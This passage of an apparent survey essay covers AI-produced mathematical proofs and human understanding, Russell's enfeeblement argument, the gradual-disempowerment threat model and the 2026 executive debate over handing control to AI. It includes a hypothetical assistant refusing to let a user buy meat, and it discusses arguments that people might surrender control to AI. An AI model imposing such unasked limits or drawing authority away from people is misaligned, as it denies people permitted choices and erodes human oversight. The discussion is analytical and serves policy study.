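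Unlike arithmetic, choosing goals is a skill that better machines can't make redundant. A calculator's answer is the same as if the person had done the sum, but when an assistant decides whether someone should change jobs, the decision is no longer that person's, however good it may be. Nussbaum lists planning one's own life among the things people are entitled to be able to do. People could hand over some of these decisions and still keep the ability, but those who hand over nearly all of them get little practice at noticing what they want.

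People also need some skills for the times when the machine stops working. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice its users get and the less ready they are when it fails, as pilots have found with autopilots. Not everyone has to keep every backup skill. A hospital needs enough doctors who can examine a bowel without AI, but they don't all have to be equally good at it. Regular sessions without the tool would maintain the skill and show whether it was declining, which one before-and-after study in four hospitals could not establish. Someone would have to pay for these sessions, because they slow the work even when the machine is running normally. Russell calls the same problem "enfeeblement" when it affects a whole civilization.

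## Can people understand what machines discover?

People can keep all their skills and still not understand what a machine has found. AI systems now answer questions that the best human experts could not, and some of the answers are too long or too strange for anyone to understand yet.

Someone who understands a result can explain why it is true, use it on a problem it wasn't made for, and extend it. This takes more than believing the result or even having a proof of it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example from his childhood in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that no two positive whole cubes add up to another cube. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18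 and 24, and the next row is 6, 6. He noticed that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a row of one repeated number, 1 × 2 × … × n.

This got him no closer to proving the theorem. But when his teachers later covered difference sequences and polynomials, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. He would not have gained that understanding if a machine had only given him the result and a proof he couldn't read.

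### A proof nobody has read

Mathematics is a good test case because a computer can check a proof completely even when no person understands it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for months. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge published no ordinary paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

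The mathematicians who maintain Lean's library confirmed the proof the next day. They checked whether the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that statement, and whether it relied on a bug in Lean. None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

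The Riemann proof is an extreme case, but it followed months of other results. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems and called what had happened to mathematics unprecedented in the history of science.

Many of the results came on October 6, when OpenAI released 372 at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they include solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI. Only 21% of the 372 were counterexamples, which can settle a question without revealing much, whereas a general proof usually contains a reason why the result is true, if anyone can find it. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans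 had apparently understood almost none of the results yet.

### What mathematicians learned from the proofs

Some proofs contained an idea that experts could extract within days. Suppose you want to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one centimetre apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have known for decades that the minimum number of colours is between four and seven. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey ruled out four by finding an arrangement of 1,581 points that needs at least five. A proof by OpenAI's model has now ruled out five.

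In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, the computer scientist William Gasarch (2026) explains the model's proof that no five-colouring exists. The proof first shows that if any five-colouring existed, there would also have to be a "weakly measurable" one, which is roughly a colouring regular enough for mathematicians to reason about the area each colour covers. It then shows that no weakly measurable five-colouring exists. Gasarch had wrongly assumed that the model had searched for a larger arrangement of points. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but nobody had used them to rule out every five-colouring. Gasarch's account fits in a few lines, and other people can now try the same method on other problems.

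OpenAI's model solved two seemingly unrelated problems using one of Roman Sauer's own methods, which replaces a geometric object with a related one from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer recognised the method. "I am stunned," he wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He already understood how it worked, but he learned how much more widely it could be applied.

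Other proofs were much harder to learn from. Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In text messages that Aaronson published, she compared OpenAI's proof to the work of someone on psychedelics. It relied on earlier results with no explanation of why they applied, and its central construction was like nothing she had seen. She found the paper impossible to read without AI.

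In September, before the largest releases, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had warned about this in a joint declaration. They argued that mathematicians solve problems only as a means to conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, didn't sign. He thinks many good mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. For those mathematicians, a machine that solves the problem first takes away what they most wanted to do.

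### Rewarding people who understand their results

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to change their institutions in response to AI. One purpose of their leading conference, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), is to let researchers learn from one another. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problems or knowing why anyone wanted to solve them. The organisers doubt that people who write such papers could answer basic questions after a talk. They also feared that reviewers would have no time for proper discussion, because they expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years.

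The 2027 rules limit each author to five submissions. Authors must put their names on their papers so that they stand behind the work, and the organisers post every submission publicly, which should discourage unfinished drafts. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, however good the proof is.

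STOC still received 1,665 submissions, slightly more than expected. The videos may help more than the limit, but they are an imperfect test. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow worries that they could count against non-native English speakers. An author can also rehearse an explanation of a result without being able to do anything else with it.

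Live questions are harder to prepare for. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a hiring proposal from a group of theory faculty. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and would test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before. One way to do this is a "chalk talk" at a blackboard, where interviewers can ask what happens without a particular assumption. Fortnow adds that an AI interviewer could also test candidates' understanding, though he suspects departments would feel queasy about it.

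These reforms also correct universities' old habit of counting papers. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that after decades of this, universities can hardly complain when machines produce papers efficiently. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result, checking it and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof".

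### Teaching people what machines have found

The best experimental evidence that people can learn new ideas from a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that distinguished its better lines of play from its worse ones. They kept only the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players.

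Four top grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the patterns. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's choices and calculations. Finally they tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first.

This is encouraging because the players were already among the best in the world and the researchers had selected ideas that human games rarely contain. But four players is a very small sample, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Players may also find the right move without being able to explain it. Because Schut and colleagues discarded every pattern that a weaker network couldn't learn, the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond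 human players.

The Unique Games proof is a newer and harder case. Moshkovitz studied it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. Within about a month she had given two whiteboard talks on it in Berkeley and was due to give a two-hour version in Texas. Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, thinks she probably understands the proof as well as anyone. So experts can sometimes turn a nearly unreadable machine proof into something they can teach, and AI can help them.

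These were some of the people best prepared to understand that proof, however, and OpenAI had released hundreds of others. If understanding each of the 372 results took five experts a month, the total would be 155 years of work for one person. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) counts roughly 8,000 research mathematicians in American universities, who together could do that much work in about a week. The total is manageable, but few people know enough about each problem. Leech and colleagues report that the model needed only about three hours of ordinary computing per result, so machines could easily produce proofs faster than specialists can absorb them.

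### Will explanations improve with the machines?

Optimists can argue that the backlog is temporary. OpenAI's papers were badly written, but Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop* that Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one. On the first night, Moshkovitz asked Astra for a precise statement of what one part of the proof achieved, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without also getting better at the rest of mathematics.

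If the optimists are right, we should judge AI developers by their systems' explanations as well as their results, and ask for a readable account whenever a developer announces a discovery. But a reader can enjoy a clear explanation and still be unable to use it, just as students with AI can hand in perfect homework and then fail the exam. Explanations also need people who can read them, and Henry Bradford, another of the mathematicians who responded to Proofs and Prompts, fears that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend years learning mathematics.

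### Truths beyond human minds

Others doubt that better explanations will always be enough. Bostrom compares people to chimpanzees, which can't learn philosophy however well someone teaches them. The comparison suggests that people may be unable to understand some truths unless they enhance their own minds.

Logic shows that some provable mathematical statements have no proof short enough for a person to read. Suppose a formula could take any statement and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. A computer could then find out whether the statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for every statement, so no such formula exists. Some provable statements must therefore have shortest proofs that are enormously longer than the statements themselves.

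The argument doesn't show that people care about any of these statements. The length of a first proof is also a poor guide, because mathematicians often find shorter ones. Jaan Parts, for example, cut de Grey's arrangement of 1,581 points to 509. Alpöge's 250,000 pages may shrink too, especially if many of them cover routine steps that an expert could skip.

If a truth really is beyond us, an AI that finds it may still increase people's capability, as with the villagers freed from malaria, but it would not increase their understanding. Such a discovery would also strengthen Bostrom's case for enhancement.

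### Are reliable answers enough?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". In his response to the Fields medallists, which Proofs and Prompts published alongside Doğan's, he notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. If he is right, we should judge AI by whether its answers are correct and useful, and leave people to understand the ones that interest them.

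His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Mathematicians relied on the proof for decades, though it fills tens of thousands of pages and no one person had ever understood all of it. In November 2026, the company Axiom Math used AI to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check. The company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. So mathematicians had been right to trust the proof without fully understanding it.

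But they did understand parts of it, and between them they knew how the parts fitted together. Even with a perfect checker, people still need to understand the question. Gasarch points out that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the computer verifies the wrong theorem. And most sciences have nothing like Lean. When a machine recommends an economic policy or a new material for a bridge, understanding why it should work is one of the main ways to predict when it will fail.

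Braverman has a different objection that would hold even if every answer were reliable. He thinks the value of mathematics lies in people's engagement with it rather than in the output, whether they do it for insight, for sport or for the joy of the craft. Machines can help people explore questions, but they can't decide what matters to people. This is a persuasive account of why mathematicians do mathematics, but it is less persuasive in medicine, where a patient waiting for a drug would gladly take one that nobody could explain.

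### Tests that could separate these views

Researchers could choose several dozen machine-made proofs and, for each one, randomly split specialists into two groups. One group would get only the proof, and the other would also get the best explanation that current AI can write. A few weeks later, without AI help, both groups would try to sketch the argument, find an error planted in an altered version, say what happens when an assumption changes, and use the method on a new problem.

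Researchers would repeat the test with each new generation of AI. If explanations improve as the machines do, specialists should need less time to pass, even on the hardest proofs. If some proofs are beyond unaided minds, scores on those should stay low however good the explanations get. One low score would not show that a proof is beyond unaided minds, since a better explanation might appear the following year, but many years of failure on the same proof would be strong evidence that it is. The Riemann proof would be a good one to include.

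Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. To test whether reliable answers are enough without understanding, researchers could ask teams to build on a set of checked theorems. Some teams would first spend months learning why the theorems are true, while others would go straight to work with AI. If the teams that understood the theorems found better questions or noticed more mistakes, understanding would be useful as well as satisfying. If they did no better, people who want to know why things are true would have to defend understanding as worth having for its own sake.

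## Can people stay in charge and share the gains?

Machines that people don't understand are also hard to control. Russell thinks people could lose control even if engineers solved every technical problem in his programme, because people would still have to agree on safe designs, enforce the agreement and keep exerting themselves.

### Agreement and enforcement

Russell wants AI researchers to agree first on what a provably beneficial system looks like, because politicians can't write sensible rules without a template. In 2022 he expected economic incentives to favour strict standards early on, since one company's failure could damage the whole industry. By September 2026 he sounded less hopeful. *Lessons from Stuart Russell*, a collection of his podcast remarks, quotes him on developers who would rather ship quickly and win market share than make sure a product is correct. Both views can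 be right, because a disaster would hurt every company, but the first to ship keeps the customers, so each has a reason to leave caution to the others.

Russell is gloomier about enforcement. A "Dr. Evil" who wanted to take over the world might remove an AI system's safety features and destroy the world instead. Russell compares this to malware, which nobody has managed to stop. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, people ban intelligent machines altogether, and Russell hopes for something less drastic. The malware comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect, because anyone with a laptop can write malware, whereas training the most advanced AI takes huge data centres, which governments can find and inspect. That advantage lasts only until the computing becomes cheap or somebody steals a finished model.

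### How people could become enfeebled

Russell takes his picture of enfeeblement from E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. They are physically weak and dislike going outside. Each knows a small part of the Machine, but nobody understands the whole. When it starts to fail, they complain, get used to the faults, and die because no one can repair it.

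Nobody in the story forces people to live like this. Russell's argument that it could happen runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines can do most tasks well, and people find many of those tasks tiring.
2. Each time people hand over a task, they gain some ease now and lose a little skill later.
3. A machine that served their long-term interests would sometimes stand back and make them exert themselves.
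4. People are short-sighted, so they design or buy machines that are slightly more helpful than that.
5. People who have lost some skill have more reason to hand over the next task, and their children may never learn it.
6. Eventually nobody can run civilization without the machines or judge whether the machines are running it well.

Small losses of skill add up. Suppose people lose 2% of their remaining practical skill with each handover. One such loss would be hard to notice, but after 50 they would have about 36% of their original skill left (0.98⁵⁰). People who would refuse to give up nearly two thirds of their skill at once might accept 50 small losses.

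This argument places the fault with the people who choose the machines. A machine playing an assistance game would stand back if people wanted a vigorous future, just as a parent lets a child struggle with her shoelaces. But it learns what people want from what they do. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Russell, describes the danger of people becoming "like lazy children tended to by machines", too undeveloped to know what they really want. Such people would provide poor evidence of human preferences, so enfeeblement would also damage the method meant to keep machines beneficial.

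The fourth and fifth steps depend on facts about human choice, and the evidence is mixed. Many of the Chinese students who used AI for homework used it to avoid effort and learned less. But people also pay for gyms, run marathons and study Go with programs they will never beat. They can also limit their own choices in advance, like a student who tells her tutor never to write an essay for her.

Most of these counterexamples are things people enjoy or compete at. Civilization also depends on people who can run a sewage works or audit a pension fund, and few would keep up those skills for fun. But only some people need to keep each skill, as with colonoscopy, and cities could pay engineers to practise running the water supply by hand. People can therefore avoid enfeeblement, but good intentions alone probably won't be enough.

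Russell suggested a simpler safeguard on the Existential Hope podcast in September 2026. He said he could see a future in which people limit AI to "certain kinds of power tools" and keep managing civilization themselves. A carpenter with a power saw works faster but still decides what to build. The idea resembles Suleyman's specialised superintelligence and would probably slow discovery in the same way. It is also hard to draw the line between using a tool and handing over management. A program that ranks applicants for housing is a tool, but if officials always accept its ranking, the ranking determines who gets a home.

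### How institutions could stop needing people

People could lose influence even if they kept all their skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately control these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and cooperation. The paper argues that the second reason may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work and cooperation.

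In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need workers. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does consumers' influence. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will tend to lose to a faster rival. People may notice the problem late, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before machines can do everything.

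People could become richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose human incomes grow by 3% a year and the whole economy, including activity that AI systems direct for their own purposes, grows by 20%. After 20 years people would be about 80% better off, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 100% to about 5%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because machines put them to more profitable use.

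Culture has had a different safeguard. Ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems could write, recommend and discuss among themselves would not have this limit. AI could also try out new slogans and conspiracy theories much faster than people learn to resist them.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has given rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights, and that it helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with machines would have less to fear from its citizens.

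The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. A second paper called *Position*, which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in how they are governed, which illustrates the worry better than poverty would. Norway is an oil-rich democracy, but it was democratic long before it found oil. That supports the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still depend on workers.

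### Objections and replies

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critic's notes, points out that people can lose wages without losing wealth, because they own the companies and the computers, so income from AI would go to human owners by default. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap copies could push those wages down to running costs, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses giving AI agents a corporate form, adds that people would still be able to vote and regulate AI.

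The critic therefore expects a few people to end up with power, rather than humans losing it altogether. If engineers get AI to do what its owners intend, the critic doubts that the few dozen people who control the leading companies and governments would let themselves be pushed aside. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and make a deal with one another. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

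This is a good objection to the claim that everybody would lose power, but it is little comfort to the billions of people who own no shares. Ownership may also protect people less than it seems to. English aristocrats kept much of their land through the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth, and eventually the political power, went to others.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies to such objections. When people hear that workers may lose their economic power, they say the state will redistribute income. When they hear that the state may stop needing its citizens, they appeal to democratic culture, and when culture looks shaky, they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the same cause weakens all these safeguards. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a one in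 five chance of failing people. The chance that all three fail is 0.8% (0.2³) if the failures are independent, but 20% if one cause brings them all about.

The critic also thinks people can wait, because a gradual problem gives them time to respond, with very capable AI to help. The reply is that the most advanced systems will probably come from a powerful company or government, and may not represent an ordinary citizen against their makers. Each step along the way also creates people who profit from it and will defend it.

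But depending on AI is not always a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, a country whose tax office runs on AI is still in charge if its parliament can replace the system. Kulveit and colleagues want statistics on things like how many major corporate decisions AI makes. It would be at least as useful to know how quickly an organisation could take those decisions back.

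### The quarrel of November 2026

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control without meaning to. In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should give up some control on purpose. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed, but she also quoted Amodei, who had said publicly in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Anthropic told her that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

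Other executives had already objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a *New York Times* event he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that an autocracy's efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talk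 about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Suleyman sided with Amodei.

These men all sell automation, though their public statements suggest that none of them wants AI to rule. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is sound for a single car but less reassuring for a whole country, because governing consists largely of tasks, such as assessing taxes, drafting regulations and deciding who qualifies for a benefit. If AI did all of these tasks from start to finish, ministers might still sign the papers but have little left to decide.

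Slogans about agency don't solve this either. The Washington Times (2025) reports that in July 2025 Altman himself described a future in which people rely on systems they can't understand and society can "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone intending harm. Amodei at least named some limits, saying he would slow or stop automation that threatened severe job losses or let AI develop its successors without adequate human supervision. His company, Anthropic, is an early test of the second limit, since Claude was already writing more than 90% of its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

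### Which decisions to hand over

The best argument for handing decisions to AI is that bad decisions hurt people. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. If self-driving cars prevented 80% of those deaths, insisting on human drivers everywhere would result in nearly a million avoidable deaths a year. The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument to politics, arguing that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that well-aligned AI might be better on every count, and that refusing to hand over control could therefore be a grave mistake. Handing over a decision can also give people more control over the result, as when a patient who wants to walk again lets a surgeon operate.

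One argument against letting AI settle moral and political questions is that people disagree about what a good answer is. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should arrive without hitting anybody, so we can measure who drives better, but people don't agree on how to divide an inheritance or what a country owes its poor. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that expertise can't justify imposing one answer on people when nobody can be certain which moral view is right. Its example is an assistant that won't let you buy meat. Even if the assistant has far more ethical expertise than you do, it is still holding you to standards you don't share.

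Taking part in a decision also has value. A jury or a town meeting may decide no better than a machine would, but the people in it are governing themselves. This matters somewhat in almost every political decision, but hardly at all in braking for a pedestrian.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. This definition allows a great deal of delegation. For example, many parliaments let an independent central bank set interest rates because they can judge the results against an inflation target and change the law if they are dissatisfied. Similarly, handing a decision to AI looks acceptable if people agree on the goal, can see whether the system meets it, and can take the decision back.

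People have to be able to take back control in practice as well as in law. A country could repeal its law on self-driving cars in an afternoon, but if nobody had learned to drive for 30 years, the repeal would change little. Enfeeblement can therefore make a reversible decision irreversible. A critic could still say that some permanent handovers would be worth it, and that might be true if AI really were wiser and kinder than any government. But people would have to be very sure that it was, because they could not correct the mistake afterwards.

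### Who gets the gains

Humanity could keep control of AI while most people gained nothing from it. Suppose 100 people each earn $10,000 a year and spend $3,000 of it on housing. AI raises their total income tenfold, from $1 million to $10 million, but one person receives the whole increase. If competition for land doubles everyone's housing costs, the other 99 have $4,000 left for everything else, down from $7,000. Their capability has shrunk even though average income has risen to $100,000. Heitzig and Potham's formula for human power penalises such inequality, while a country's output figures don't take it into account.

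Russell warns that corporations, elites or countries may hoard general-purpose AI and its benefits, and that economic incentives may sometimes slow its spread. A company with a far better system than its rivals might earn more by using it to enter their markets than by selling them access. Safety concerns may also limit access. Castro mentions reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether some internal models can be released safely. Holding back a dangerous model is responsible, but it also leaves the model's benefits with the company, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is being cautious or hoarding those benefits.

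In 2026, OpenAI published proposals for sharing the gains from AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* calls them more comprehensive than anything from public policymakers, but warns that technology companies' proposals are likely to serve the companies' own interests. Income support, public ownership and access to computing are all backed by some evidence from outside AI.

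Income support is the best-tested way to share the gains. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) reported on a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The people with the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others. Their stress fell in the first year, but this faded by the second. In Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that villagers who expected monthly payments for 12 years built up more business activity than those who expected them for only two, and that people did not work less overall. A secure promise of income seems to let people plan for more, which is close to what Sen means by capability. But people in both trials could still find jobs, so neither trial shows what happens in a society where most people can't.

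Public ownership would give citizens a share of the profits. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, though more people worked part-time. Alaska also shows how citizens come to depend on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, but poor people may have to sell them. After the Russian government handed out privatisation vouchers in 1992, many people sold theirs cheaply and a few buyers became very rich. Shares that pay an income and can't be sold would avoid that problem.

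Access to computing would let people use AI for their own purposes, not just receive money from its owners. The American government began a pilot programme in 2024 that gives researchers and teachers time on powerful computers. But equipment alone may do little for most people. In a randomised trial of about 300 poor rural schools in Peru, Julian Cristia and colleagues found no improvement in maths or reading when children were given laptops. The Nigerian pupils who learned so much English with AI had teachers beside them. Public computing would therefore need to come with people who can teach others to use it, and it would still not give anyone access to a model that its developer keeps in-house.
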